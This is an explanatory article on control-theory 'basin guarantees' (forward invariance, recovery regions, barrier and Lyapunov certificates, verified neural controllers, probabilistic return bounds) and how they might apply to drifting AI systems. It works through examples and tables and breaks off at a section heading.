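# Basin guarantees for dynamic AI systems: returning to a safe region after bounded perturbations

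## What is a basin guarantee, and why is it about correcting drift?

A basin guarantee is a claim that if a push no larger than a stated size moves a changing system out of a safe region, the system will return within a stated time and with a stated probability. It combines two older ideas from control theory, the branch of mathematics and engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, power grids and robots. These are a region that the system never leaves and a wider region from which it returns.

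"Basin guarantee" is a descriptive label, as control theory has a term for each part of the claim but none for the whole. Control theorists call a region that a system never leaves forward-invariant or positively invariant, and they call the region from which it returns a basin, region or domain of attraction. Textbooks such as Blanchini and Miani's *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (2008) are organised around several of these terms. AI researchers have borrowed the word "basin" more loosely, for instance for Paul Christiano's idea that an AI that accepts correction would tend to keep accepting it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* disputes that usage.

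Basin guarantees matter for AI because a deployed model's behaviour can change, while a safety test records it at only one moment. A language model's behaviour depends on the conversation so far, and developers also fine-tune models (train them further on new data) and replace them with updated versions. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, argue that in settings such as tutoring and therapy, harm often builds up gradually over a conversation even though each reply is acceptable on its own. A tutoring model may start by pitching its explanations well but become too advanced or too repetitive over many turns. A filter that judges replies one at a time may find nothing to block, so the system also needs a way to bring a drifting conversation back.

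### A car in its lane

A car on a motorway illustrates the parts of the guarantee. The *state* of a system consists of the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. The car's state has to include its heading and speed as well as its position across the road, because a car in the middle of the lane could be pointing straight ahead or at the crash barrier. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state into the next one, and here they include the driver's steering. The *safe set*, S, is the collection of states that count as acceptable, such as those in which the car is between the lane markings and points roughly along the road. Someone has to choose S, because physics doesn't determine which states are acceptable.

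A *perturbation* is a push on the state from outside its normal dynamics, such as a gust of wind or a pothole, and it is *bounded* when its size has a stated limit. Engineers usually call small, continuous pushes *disturbances*. A guarantee has to limit both these and the rare large pushes. *Drift* is gradual movement of the state through many small changes. For example, a road that slopes towards its edge moves a car a few centimetres each second, and none of these movements looks dangerous by itself.

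A set is *forward-invariant* if the system never leaves it once inside, and *robustly forward-invariant* if this holds under every disturbance up to a stated size. With an attentive driver and moderate wind, the lane is robustly forward-invariant. The *recovery region* contains the states from which the system returns to the safe set S. It includes the hard shoulder, since a driver there can steer back, but not the ditch. The *return time* is the number of steps from a perturbation until the state is back in S.

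Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call a set forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, and they call a system safe with respect to a set exactly when that set is forward invariant. Meng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*, add a disturbance to this definition. The rule of motion can be off at every instant by any vector up to a fixed length, and every resulting trajectory must stay in the set. A state belongs to their domain of attraction only if every disturbed trajectory from it, not just most of them, converges to the target set.

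Ramnauth and colleagues write a deployed AI model in this form. At step t the system has a state s(t), which covers the dialogue history, the model's internal representations, the condition of any tools and whatever other context has built up. The model picks an action a(t), such as a reply or a tool call. The next state is then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), ξ(t)),

where f stands for the dynamics and ξ for everything unpredictable about the user and the outside world. They take forward invariance of a safe set as the central objective. If training continues while the system runs, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) belong to the state as well.

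The comparison between cars and conversations is loose in one important way, because a camera can measure the distance to a lane marking, but nobody can directly observe whether a conversation is still in S. Ramnauth and colleagues concede that in practice neither f nor the safe set is fully known. Developers therefore use a *proxy measure*, a test score or classifier output that stands in for S. Any guarantee about the proxy applies to S only to the extent that the two agree.

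### The full statement

The guarantee is that from every state in the recovery region R, under any disturbances of size at most W, the system reaches the safe set S within T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. Most uses also need S to be robustly forward-invariant, so that the system stays in S once it returns.

| Quantity | Symbol | Usual name in control theory |
|---|---|---|
| State | x | state |
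| Safe set | S | safe set, or target set where the concern is return |
| Recovery region | R | basin, region or domain of attraction |
| Disturbance limit | W | disturbance bound |
| Return time | T | convergence time |
| Failure probability | δ | zero in worst-case analysis |

If the disturbances have a hard limit and the analysis covers the worst of them, δ is zero. If the disturbances or the system's own responses are random, the guarantee becomes probabilistic and also depends on how long the system runs. To prove such a guarantee, control theorists usually look for a *certificate*, a function of the state whose change from one step to the next rules out leaving the safe region or forces a return to it.

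The quantities depend on one another, and R and T in particular cannot be set separately. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, point out that in many smooth systems the convergence time grows without limit as the starting point approaches the edge of the basin, so no finite deadline covers the whole basin. Their remedy is a finite-time basin, which contains only the starting points that return within a cutoff T. They note that this is often what people care about anyway, since a long excursion can be catastrophic even if the system eventually recovers.

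The guarantee also puts no limit on where the system goes on its way back. Morr and colleagues describe systems in which a disturbed state first moves further from its resting point before turning back. If some states are intolerable even briefly, the guarantee has to exclude them explicitly. Meng and colleagues define a specification that does this, called reach-avoid-stay, which requires the system to reach the target within a finite time, remain there, and never touch a listed unsafe set on the way. They add that these aims can conflict, because the only route to the target may run through the unsafe region.

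How long the system must stay in the safe region after returning is a further choice. The strictest requirement is permanent invariance, meaning that the system never leaves again. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker requirement for machines under computer control. The system must recover within a time α (recoverability) and then stay recovered for a period β (durability). A system can do better on one and worse on the other, so the method scores them as a pair instead of combining them into a single number.

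### Why staying is not enough

Much of the safety literature in control theory is about invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe region S never leaves it. If a perturbation can push the system out of S, it also needs a way to return.

In a frozen system, the next state always equals the present one, so a state that is in a set stays in it. Every set is therefore forward-invariant, including S and the set of states with the car in the ditch. But the system cannot return to a set after being moved out of it. A car parked on the hard shoulder, for example, never gets back into its lane. Similarly, the weights in a model file on a disk remain in any set that contains them, but if someone alters them, they stay altered. When researchers change a model's weights slightly and find that it still behaves safely, the range of changes over which this holds is called a *weight-space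 safety basin*. It measures how much change the model tolerates and does not imply that the model returns after a change.

Invariance can be uninformative in a moving system too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the alignment of an AI system as a number τ between 0 and 1, which human verification pushes up and drift pulls down:

rate of change of τ = V − τ(V + D),

with V for the verification effort and D for the drift pressure. (The original has longer symbols.) The interval from 0 to 1 is forward-invariant. At τ = 0 the rate of change is V, which is never negative, and at τ = 1 it is −D, which is never positive, so τ cannot cross either end. But if verification stops, V is zero and τ decays exponentially towards 0, all without leaving the invariant interval. The proof of invariance shows that a proportion remains a proportion.

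A more useful safe set in that model would be, for example, τ of at least 0.9. For constant V and D, τ settles at V/(V + D), so the interval from 0.9 to 1 is invariant only if V is at least nine times D, which puts the resting value at 0.9 or higher. If V is strictly more than nine times D, τ also returns to the interval from any lower value in finite time. The equation is stylised, and the factor of nine is not based on measurements of real oversight. It still illustrates that a claim about a meaningful safe set is a claim about how strong the correction is relative to the drift.

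A system can also return to S without staying there. A driver who overcorrects, for example, may swing from one shoulder to the other, returning to the lane every few seconds but never staying in it for long. Researchers therefore measure the two properties separately. *Basin stability* is the probability that a system returns to the desired attractor, the state or cycle that it settles into, after a large random push. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2015) introduces survivability, the fraction of starting states whose paths remain within the desirable region up to a given time. A system can have high basin stability but low survivability if it passes through damaging conditions on its way back.

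The term "asymptotic stability" can hide the separation between staying in a set and returning to it, because it covers both. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) note in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward-invariant, and that engineers often want asymptotic stability, the stronger property, in practice. The implication follows from the definition, which requires the state's distance from the set to stay under a bound that is zero if the state starts inside the set and shrinks over time if it starts outside. A forward-invariant set need not be asymptotically stable, as the frozen system shows. Ames and colleagues give the practical reason for wanting both properties. In theory, a well-designed controller never lets the system leave the safe set, but noise and modelling errors may force it out, and safety then depends on whether the controller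 drives it back.

A frozen system no longer stays where it is once disturbances are added. If each step adds a small push to the state, the pushes can add up and carry it out of S. Staying in S and returning to S then both require a correction that acts against the push, but in different places. To stay in S, the system needs a correction at the boundary of S that at least matches the largest disturbance. To return from further out, it needs a correction that exceeds the disturbance everywhere between that boundary and the point to which the perturbation moved the state.

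### A worked example in one variable

Let the state be a single number x, with 0 as the ideal value, and let

next x = 0.9x + 0.004x³ + w.

The first term removes a tenth of the deviation at every step. The second weakens that correction as x moves away from 0. The disturbance w can take any value from −0.1 to 0.1 at each step, and S runs from −2 to 2. The rule is symmetric, so we only need to follow positive x.

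Without disturbance, one step moves x towards 0 by 0.1x − 0.004x³, the correcting force. This force is 0.168 at x = 2, peaks at about 0.192 near x = 2.89, falls to 0.144 at x = 4, and vanishes at x = 5. Beyond 5 it changes sign and drives x outward, so the undisturbed recovery region lies strictly between −5 and 5. Morr and colleagues would call 5 the minimal critical shock, the smallest push away from the resting point that can prevent return.

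S is robustly forward-invariant. The rule is increasing in x, so the worst case inside S is to start at the edge and receive the largest outward push. That gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.004 × 8 + 0.1 = 1.932, which is still inside S. No sequence of disturbances can delay the return to S more than a constant outward push of 0.1, because a larger x now means a larger x at every later step.

If a single large perturbation carries the state to 4, the correction there is 0.144 and the disturbance cancels at most 0.1 of it, so x falls by at least 0.044, to 3.956 or lower. x falls slowly at first, then faster as it moves towards the zone where the correction is strongest. In the worst case, x is about 2.07 after 25 steps and 1.9993 after 26. This completes a basin guarantee with S from −2 to 2, R from −4 to 4, W = 0.1, T = 26 and δ = 0.

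| Position after the push | Steps back to S without disturbance | Steps back to S in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 26 |
| 4.3 | 14 | 39 |
| 4.39 | 15 | 64 |
| 4.5 | 16 | may never return |

At x = 4.5 the correction is only 0.0855. Repeated outward disturbances of 0.1 outweigh it, moving x to 4.5145 and then further out at each later step. The edge of the recovery region is where the correction equals the disturbance, so 0.1x − 0.004x³ = 0.1, or x³ − 25x + 25 = 0. The larger positive solution is about 4.39. Disturbances of this size cannot push x out of S, but they shrink the recovery region from 5 to about 4.39. The worst-case return time grows without limit as the starting point approaches this edge from inside, and the table shows the start of that growth.

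If x is between 4.39 and about 5.44, whether it returns depends on which disturbances occur. Past 5.44, even a constant inward push of 0.1 can't bring it back. A worst-case guarantee has to exclude the whole uncertain range, but a guarantee that tolerates a small probability of failure might include some of it.

The same equation has a smaller positive solution, at about 1.05. If x starts near 0 and every disturbance pushes it upward, x drifts towards 1.05 but never passes it. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, describes a general property of this sort, in which the influence of the starting point fades and the remaining deviation stays under a bound set by the size of the disturbance. The example has this property only within its recovery region. *Robust Regions of Attraction Generation for State-Constrained Perturbed Discrete-Time Polynomial Systems* (2018), which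 deals with disturbed polynomial rules like this one, uses a stricter definition in which every trajectory has to approach the equilibrium itself. A disturbance that never dies away makes that impossible here, which is one reason to make the target a set rather than a point.

### What happens when the disturbance grows

If the limit on w rises from 0.1 to 0.15, S remains invariant because the correction at its edge, 0.168, still exceeds the limit. But the two balance points move towards each other, to about 1.69 and 3.93, so a state at 4 now lies outside the recovery region. Checking only that the system stays in S would not reveal that return from 4 is no longer guaranteed.

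When w exceeds 0.168, S is no longer invariant, though the loss is gradual at first. With w up to 0.18, a state can leave the interval from −2 to 2 but not the slightly wider one from −2.3 to 2.3. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of controllers. Below a certain size of disturbance, the original safe set remains invariant and the system returns to it. Above that size, the same holds only for an inflated set, which includes some states the designer meant to exclude.

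Their theorem supplies an inflated set however large the disturbance, because the controller's correction can grow as needed. In the example, the correcting force peaks at about 0.192. Once w can exceed that, the two balance points have met near 2.89 and disappeared, and no bounded interval is invariant. Sontag gives a related case in which the correction levels off. In continuous time, let x change at the rate −arctan x + u, where u is the input from outside. The pull towards 0 never exceeds about 1.57 (half of π), so a constant input of 2 drives x to infinity. The same system always returns to 0 without input, so recovery in the absence of disturbances doesn't show how large a disturbance a system can withstand.

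Without any correction, the rule becomes next x = x + w. From 0, with outward pushes of 0.1, x reaches 2 after 20 steps and leaves S at step 21. A construction in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) gives the same figure. For each k, it identifies the set of states that can remain within the allowed region for at least k steps whatever the disturbance does. As k grows, this set can only shrink or stay the same. Under mild conditions, if any states remain in the limit, they form the largest robustly invariant set. In this example, the k-step set runs from −2 + 0.1k to 2 − 0.1k, so it contains only 0 at k = 20 and is empty at k = 21.

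Smaller disturbances delay the exit but don't prevent it. Without the correction, x can still leave S at step 201 when w is limited to 0.01. With the correction, x starting at 0 never passes 1.05, even when the disturbances are ten times as large. A basin guarantee is therefore a claim about correcting drift. However tightly each change is limited, the total can keep growing, and only a force that depends on the current state can stop the accumulation.

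### Repeated pushes, and edges that small tests miss

The guarantee from 4 covers one large perturbation followed by ordinary disturbances. If large perturbations can recur, their frequency must be limited as well as their size. Suppose pushes of size 2 keep arriving, and one takes the state from the edge of S to 4. Ten steps later, in the worst case, x is still about 3.37, and a second push takes it to 5.37, where the system runs away even without disturbances. If the pushes come at least 26 steps apart, the state is back in S before each one and the guarantee applies again. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) extends this to random perturbations. It defines an independence time, after which the state no longer depends on the last push, and shows that when pushes are further apart than this, the chance of leaving the basin follows from how often they come and how likely a single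 one is to push the state out.

The example also shows that a system's response to small perturbations reveals little about its response to large ones. Near 0 the undisturbed system loses 10 percent of its deviation per step, and at x = 1 it loses 9.6 percent. An observer who saw only pushes of that size would reasonably fit the rule next x = 0.9x, under which the system returns from any starting point. The data contain almost no sign of the edge at 5. Finding it requires knowing the dynamics far from the resting point, or pushing the system that far and observing the result.

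Morr and colleagues found comparable problems when they tracked recovery in simplified climate and ecology models. In a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the ocean current that carries warm water north, the basin of the present strong circulation shrinks as fresh water flows in, and it vanishes at a critical inflow. Median return times lengthened as the system approached that point, as expected, but fell sharply just before it, possibly because the slowest starting points were no longer in the basin and so no longer counted towards the median. In a predator-prey model, the share of starting points that led back to coexistence stayed well above zero until the coexisting state disappeared, then dropped abruptly to zero.

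## How can a return to the safe region be proved?

In the worked example, following the single worst sequence of disturbances was enough, but with several variables, usually no single sequence is the worst. Control theorists instead look for a certificate and check how its value can change in one step. If the check covers every state in a region and every allowed disturbance, it shows what happens over any number of steps.

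### Barrier functions: proving that the state stays

A barrier function B separates acceptable from unacceptable states by its sign. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, sets out the conditions for a continuous-time system. B must be zero or positive at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Wherever B equals zero, it must increase as the system moves, under every disturbance up to the stated size.

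The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a trajectory starts where B is at least zero and later reaches a state where B is negative. Before that, there was a last moment at which B was at least zero. B changes continuously, so it was exactly zero at that moment. But B increases wherever it is zero, so it was positive immediately afterwards, which contradicts that moment being the last.

Liu points out that an early formulation used a weaker condition, requiring only that B be "not decreasing" at the boundary, and that this is unsound. For example, let x move to the right at speed 1 and let B = −x³, so that B is at least zero when x is at most 0. At x = 0 the slope of B is zero, so the weaker condition holds, but the state still crosses the boundary.

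A system that moves in steps can jump over the boundary without landing on it, so the check has to cover every state in S, not only those at the edge. In the worked example, we can take B = 2 − |x|. From any state in S, the next |x| is at most 1.932, so B is at least 0.068 after every step.

### Lyapunov functions: proving that the state returns

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the state is from the target, and it must fall at every step outside the target. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) uses an argument that also limits how many steps the return can take. Suppose that whenever V is between c₁ and c₂, it falls by at least ε in one step, whatever the disturbance. If V stayed in that range for k steps, it would end at or below c₂ − kε. Once k exceeds (c₂ − c₁)/ε, this bound is less than c₁, so V must have fallen below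 c₁ within k steps.

In the worked example, let V = |x|, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 4. The smallest possible fall in one step is

0.1|x| − 0.004|x|³ − 0.1,

which is 0.068 at |x| = 2, about 0.092 near 2.89 and 0.044 at 4. The distance |x| therefore falls by at least 0.044 at every step between 2 and 4. It has to fall by 2 in total, and 2/0.044 is about 45.5, so the state is back in S within 46 steps. The true worst case is 26.

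The bound is valid but conservative because it treats every step as the slowest, although the state moves twice as fast through the middle of the band. The bound loosens quickly as the starting point approaches the edge of the recovery region at about 4.39, where the slowest step shrinks to zero.

| Starting point | Steps that the certificate guarantees | True worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 26 |
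| 4.3 | 193 | 39 |
| 4.39 | about 4,100 | 64 |

We can avoid some of this loss by splitting the band at 3.5. V falls by at least 0.044 per step above that point and at least 0.068 per step below it, so the two parts take at most 12 and 23 steps, and the bound drops from 46 to 35. The best possible V is the worst-case number of steps remaining. It falls by at least 1 at every step and gives a bound of exactly 26, but we would need to know the answer already to write it down.

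With several variables, the shape of V also matters. A car that points away from its lane moves further out before it comes back, so its distance from the lane can't serve as V. Instead, V has to combine position and heading. Engineers often choose a quadratic function because it is easy to check, but the region it certifies is an ellipsoid. If the true recovery region has a different shape, or unsafe states cut into it, the ellipsoid leaves out many states that would return.

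### When a certificate must exist

If a search finds no certificate, the system may not return to the safe region, or the search may have tried the wrong functions. Converse theorems partly resolve this ambiguity by showing that a system with the desired property must have a certificate.

Meng and colleagues prove such a theorem for systems that, under all disturbances up to a given size, converge to a target set and never touch a specified unsafe set. For any such system, a single smooth function V covers every starting state from which this holds. V is zero on the target and grows without limit towards the edge of the region it covers. As the system moves, V falls at a rate at least equal to its own value.

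This function proves both safety and return. V never rises, so the state can't reach the edge, where V would be infinite. Every unsafe state lies beyond that edge, so the state stays safe. V also shrinks at least exponentially, so it takes at most ln(V₀/c) units of time to fall from V₀ to a smaller value c. This time limit is longer for starting points nearer the edge, where V₀ is larger, as in the worked example.

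The result is slightly weaker for reach-avoid-stay specifications, which set a single deadline for all starting states. Meng and colleagues show that if a system meets such a specification under disturbances up to δ, a certificate exists for every disturbance limit smaller than δ. A certificate may not exist for δ itself.

Their counterexample is a single variable x that changes at the rate −x + x² + d, where the disturbance d lies between −0.25 and 0.25. It starts between −1 and −0.9, the target runs from −0.25 to 0.5, and states from 0.6 upwards are unsafe. Under a constant disturbance of 0.25, the rate equals (x − 0.5)². A state that starts below 0.5 approaches 0.5 but never passes it, so the system meets the specification. Any state above 0.5, however, grows to infinity. A Lyapunov function must decrease at every state just outside the target, which is impossible where the disturbance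 can drive the state away from the target. The restoring pull, x − x², peaks at 0.25, exactly the disturbance limit, so the disturbance can cancel it completely. With any smaller limit, some pull remains and a certificate exists.

Liu uses the same kind of spare margin to derive return from invariance. A forward-invariant set need not attract anything, as the frozen system showed. But if a bounded set is invariant under disturbances up to δ, and the actual disturbances stay below some smaller limit δ′, then states just outside the set return to it. If a nearby state could escape, the unused allowance, δ − δ′, would be enough to alter its path so that it began inside the set and still ended outside. That would contradict invariance under disturbances up to δ.

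The theorem may cover only a thin band around the set. In a continuous-time version of the worked example, S stays invariant under disturbances up to 0.168, while the actual disturbance limit is 0.1. With the time scale Liu uses in the proof, the argument guarantees return from only about 0.03 beyond the edge of S, although the true recovery region extends about 2.39 beyond it. A test that the system stays in S therefore implies some ability to return, but a claim about large pushes needs a separate certificate.

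As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, their theorems are not constructive. An engineer who knows that a certificate exists still has to find it.

### Intervals and neural-network controllers

The search is hardest when the controller is a neural network, because the formula that maps the machine's state to a command may have thousands of terms. The methods below rely on software that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs at once.

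Interval analysis is the simplest way to get such bounds. It replaces numbers with ranges, so that [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. In the worked example, if x is in S = [−2, 2], then 0.9x is in [−1.8, 1.8], 0.004x³ is in [−0.032, 0.032], and w is in [−0.1, 0.1]. Their sum is in [−1.932, 1.932], which is inside S, so this one calculation proves that S is robustly forward-invariant.

However, the result depends on how we write the rule. An engineer might write it as the old state minus a correction, x − (0.1x − 0.004x³) + w. Interval arithmetic handles each x separately, so it ignores that the correction is large exactly when x is large. It now gives a range from −2.332 to 2.332, and the proof fails even though the system is the same.

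*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) addresses this problem for neural controllers. The method uses a program called CROWN to bound the network's output between two parallel linear functions over a given box of states. It combines the linear part with the machine's equations before computing any ranges, which preserves most of the controller's stabilising effect. It then checks each face of the box. If the motion on every face points inwards or along the face for every disturbance, no trajectory can leave the box.

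The same calculation can also prove return. The corners of the box move according to the computed bounds. If the first box passes the check, each new box lies inside the last, and the boxes shrink towards a final box that attracts every state in the first. In the worked example, the equivalent is to apply the interval calculation repeatedly, starting from the range −4 to 4. The range first shrinks to −3.956 to 3.956, is inside S after 26 steps, and then approaches −1.05 to 1.05. The intervals give the exact return time, which the simple Lyapunov function did not.

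Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles in a plane, a leader and a follower, whose positions and velocities make up eight variables. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units steers the leader, a conventional controller steers the follower, and each acceleration can be off by up to 0.005. Upright boxes suit many systems poorly, so they tilted the coordinates to fit the motion. They verified the first set in 0.38 seconds and a family of 93 nested sets in about 40 seconds. The first set is small. It keeps the leader within 0.06 of its resting point along each axis, while the obstacles are centred 4 units away along each axis. They did not compare the method with a baseline.

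### A certified set for a controller that nobody may change

Some methods adjust the controller and its certificate together until the proof succeeds. A regulator who receives a finished product can't adjust the controller. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) treat the controller as fixed and search only for a forward-invariant set.

The available verification program, α,β-CROWN (a successor to CROWN), accepts only boxes as inputs, but a nonlinear system rarely has a box-shaped invariant set. They therefore train a second, invertible network that warps the state space. They fix a cube in the warped space and adjust the warping until the cube appears to be invariant. During training, they penalise states that leave a slightly smaller cube within three steps, and they search for the states that violate this condition most.

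α,β-CROWN then checks whether every state in the cube is still in the cube one step later. If so, this proves that a state starting in the cube never leaves it. Reversing the warp turns the cube into a curved invariant set in the original space. Errors in training can make the check fail, but they can't make it pass when the cube isn't invariant.

Song and colleagues trained 45 controllers for three standard simulated machines and found an invariant set for every one.

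| Machine | Variables | Sets found | Baseline | Median volume, as a share of the preferred volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 73% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 39% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off, in a plane | 6 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.02% |

The comparison somewhat favors the method. The baseline normally adjusts the controller as it searches, but Song and colleagues switched that off because no existing method addressed their exact problem. The preferred volume is the volume of a box that experts chose in advance. The aircraft's sets have only a tiny fraction of that volume, but their median width along each axis is between 18 and 119 percent of the preferred width, so they must be thin, slanted or curved shapes that fill little of a box drawn around them.

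These proofs show only that a state starting inside the set stays there, not what happens to a state that starts outside it. The model also has no disturbance term, so the proofs don't account for a gust of wind, for example. If the program had verified that every state lands in the smaller cube used in training, that would have left some room for disturbances, but the final check uses the full cube.

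### Learning a recovery region and then verifying it

Serry and colleagues address return to the safe region under disturbances. They use a neural network as the certificate, and the system it certifies can have any kind of controller or none.

They start from a function that would be ideal if it could be computed. The function sums penalties over all future steps. Each penalty depends on the worst state that the disturbances could produce at that step. It grows with that state's distance from the target and is infinite if the state is unsafe. The sum is finite for exactly those starting states that return safely under every disturbance. They rescale the sum so that it is below 1 inside the recovery region and equal to 1 outside. Like the worst-case return time in the worked example, this function shows which states return safely, so they train a network to approximate it.

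The network learns from simulations of 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences from each sampled starting state. It is also trained to satisfy a consistency condition, which requires the sum from the present state to equal the present penalty plus the sum from the next step onwards. Random sequences can miss the worst case, and the network only approximates the function, so its output is not yet a proof.

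The verification has three stages:

1. Standard analysis supplies a small ellipsoid around the target from which return is already certain, and a Lyapunov check enlarges it.
2. α,β-CROWN confirms that every state where the network's output is below a threshold ω₁ lies in this ellipsoid.
3. It then confirms that between ω₁ and a higher threshold ω₂, every state is safe and the output falls by at least ε per step under every disturbance.

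Every state below ω₂ reaches the ellipsoid within a bounded number of steps, by the argument with c₁ and c₂, and then converges to the target. Poor training shrinks the certified region or makes verification fail, but it can't produce a false certificate.

Serry and colleagues tried this on three systems with two variables and one with three. One of the two-variable systems models two connected power generators. Its damping can vary between 0.25 and 0.75 from step to step, and two discs of states are forbidden. The three-variable system is a rod hanging from a loose pin, and the pin's position is uncertain by 4 percent of the rod's length in either direction. Verifying each system took about 20 to 43 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

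They compared the method with enlarged ellipsoids and with networks trained without disturbances. On the three systems where they ran both comparisons, their method certified the largest region when verification included the full range of disturbances. The networks trained without disturbances failed that verification altogether on the generators and the rod, but certified the largest regions when verification left disturbances out too. A certificate built for the undisturbed system can therefore look better until someone tests it against disturbances. The ellipsoids gave reasonable regions in every case, despite their fixed shape. On the fourth system, the new method certified a larger region than both the ellipsoid and an earlier published estimate, although that estimate assumed that the uncertain quantity never changes.

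The method needs an initial region to grow from. Standard techniques provide one when the target is a single resting point with suitable stability, as it was in all four tests. For more general target sets, Serry and colleagues call finding an initial region highly nontrivial and an open problem.

### Return without written equations

All of these methods need the equations of motion. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that needs only a simulator to compute the next state from the current state and an action. The algorithm sits between a learning robot and its motors and replaces unsafe actions.

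The certificate is a safety index φ, which is positive in dangerous states. For a robot near an obstacle, its simplest form is

φ = σ + d_min − d + k × (closing speed),

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance allowed and σ is an extra margin. The speed term matters because a fast robot may be certain to crash while it is still some distance away. Their design rule for this form requires k to be at least the robot's top speed divided by its strongest braking. That is the time it needs to stop.

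At each step, the algorithm considers actions that would leave φ no higher than the larger of φ − η and 0, and looks for the one closest to the robot's own choice. If η is positive, the Lyapunov argument applies again: φ falls by at least η per step, so the robot is back in the safe region within about φ/η steps. In the continuous-time design rule, however, η is zero. This is enough to prove that the robot stays in the safe region, but φ could remain constant if the robot is outside it. To prove return, Zhao and colleagues add a component called a convergence trigger and show that φ then converges in finite time for any interval between control steps.

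In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, the algorithm had no safety violations and earned about 95 percent of the reward of leading safe-learning methods. The proof covers robots and obstacles that move in a plane and can be treated as circles. It assumes that speeds and accelerations are bounded and that the simulator is exact. The continuous-time version also assumes that at most one obstacle is dangerous at a time.

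### What a language model lacks

These proofs require dynamics that someone can write down or query, a state that the controller can measure, and a mathematically defined safe set. Proofs that allow disturbances also require a limit on the size of those disturbances. A language model meets some of these requirements better than a robot does.

A developer can run the model on any conversation, and so can at least simulate the model's part of the dynamics. But the next state of a conversation also depends on the user and on outside tools. The developer can simulate the user too, but any proof then applies to the simulated user, not necessarily to real ones.

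The model's own state is easy to measure, since a developer can record every word of the context, every internal activation and every weight, but its size makes a proof difficult. The certified systems above have between two and eight variables, whereas a long conversation has many thousands of words and a large model has billions of weights. The record also leaves out the user's beliefs and intentions, which affect what happens next.

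The clearest gap is in defining the safe set. A program can check at every state whether the rod is within 45 degrees of its resting position, because that condition is an inequality. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a conversation that is becoming harmful, so even a perfect proof would apply only to a proxy measure.

Disturbances to a conversation are also hard to limit usefully. Harapanahalli and colleagues could cap each error in acceleration at 0.005. Capping the length of a user's message is easy, but one short sentence can change the subject, the instructions and the stakes at once. If the worst allowed message can always push the conversation out of the recovery region, a worst-case guarantee is impossible, and any claim that the system will return has to depend on how likely such messages are.

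## What does "with high probability" promise over a long run?

If even one allowed disturbance can push a system beyond recovery, a guarantee of return has to be probabilistic. But "the system returns with 99 percent probability" can mean two things. Suppose an engineer gives that figure for a car that slides on ice and has to get back into its lane. The engineer may mean that wind and ruts are random, and that the car fails to recover from about one slide in a hundred. Or the engineer may be 99 percent sure of a tyre model under which the car always recovers, but have no idea what happens if the model is wrong.

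Over 100 slides, these two meanings give different chances that the car recovers every time. If failures come from independent random gusts, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the doubt is about the tyre model, the chance is at least 99 percent, because the model is either right for all 100 slides or wrong for all of them. The remaining 1 percent is more worrying in that case, since the car might fail every time, and so might every other car with the same tyres.

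The δ in a basin guarantee is the chance that random disturbances keep the correction from working. *Confidence* is the probability that an analyst working from limited data obtains a correct model or certificate. A claim that depends on both random disturbances and limited data needs both numbers.

### Small risks over many steps and shocks

*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) defines a probability for each half of a basin guarantee. The probability of staying is the chance that a system starting in the safe set remains there until a horizon T. The probability of returning is the chance that a system starting outside the set enters it before T. A longer horizon can only lower the probability of staying and raise the probability of returning. Even a momentary visit counts as a return, so a claim of lasting recovery needs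 both probabilities.

Many controllers limit only the risk in the next instant. Wang and colleagues point out that these small risks accumulate, so the system can still be unlikely to stay safe over the long run. Their controller tracks the long-run probability of safety and chooses actions that keep it from falling below the required level. In effect, they apply forward invariance to that probability instead of to the system's state.

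The accumulation is easy to calculate if the chance of failure is the same each time, whatever happened before.

| Chance of failure each time | Number of times | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million per step | 1,000 steps | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million per step | 1 million steps | 63% |
| 1 in a million per step | 5 million steps | 99.3% |
| 1 in 100 per shock | 10 shocks | 10% |
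| 1 in 100 per shock | 100 shocks | 63% |

To have a 99 percent chance of recovering from every one of 100 shocks, a system needs about a 99.99 percent chance of recovering from each. To keep the chance of leaving S below 1 percent over a million steps, the chance per step has to be about one in 100 million.

These figures depend on how the failures are related. If we know only that each of 100 shocks has a 1 percent chance of causing failure, the chance of surviving them all could be anything from zero to 99 percent. A basin guarantee is stronger because it holds from every state in the recovery region R, whatever happened earlier. The chance of surviving 100 shocks is therefore at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, even if the failures aren't independent, as long as the system is back in S before each shock and no shock carries it outside R.

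### Bounding the chance of ever reaching a high level

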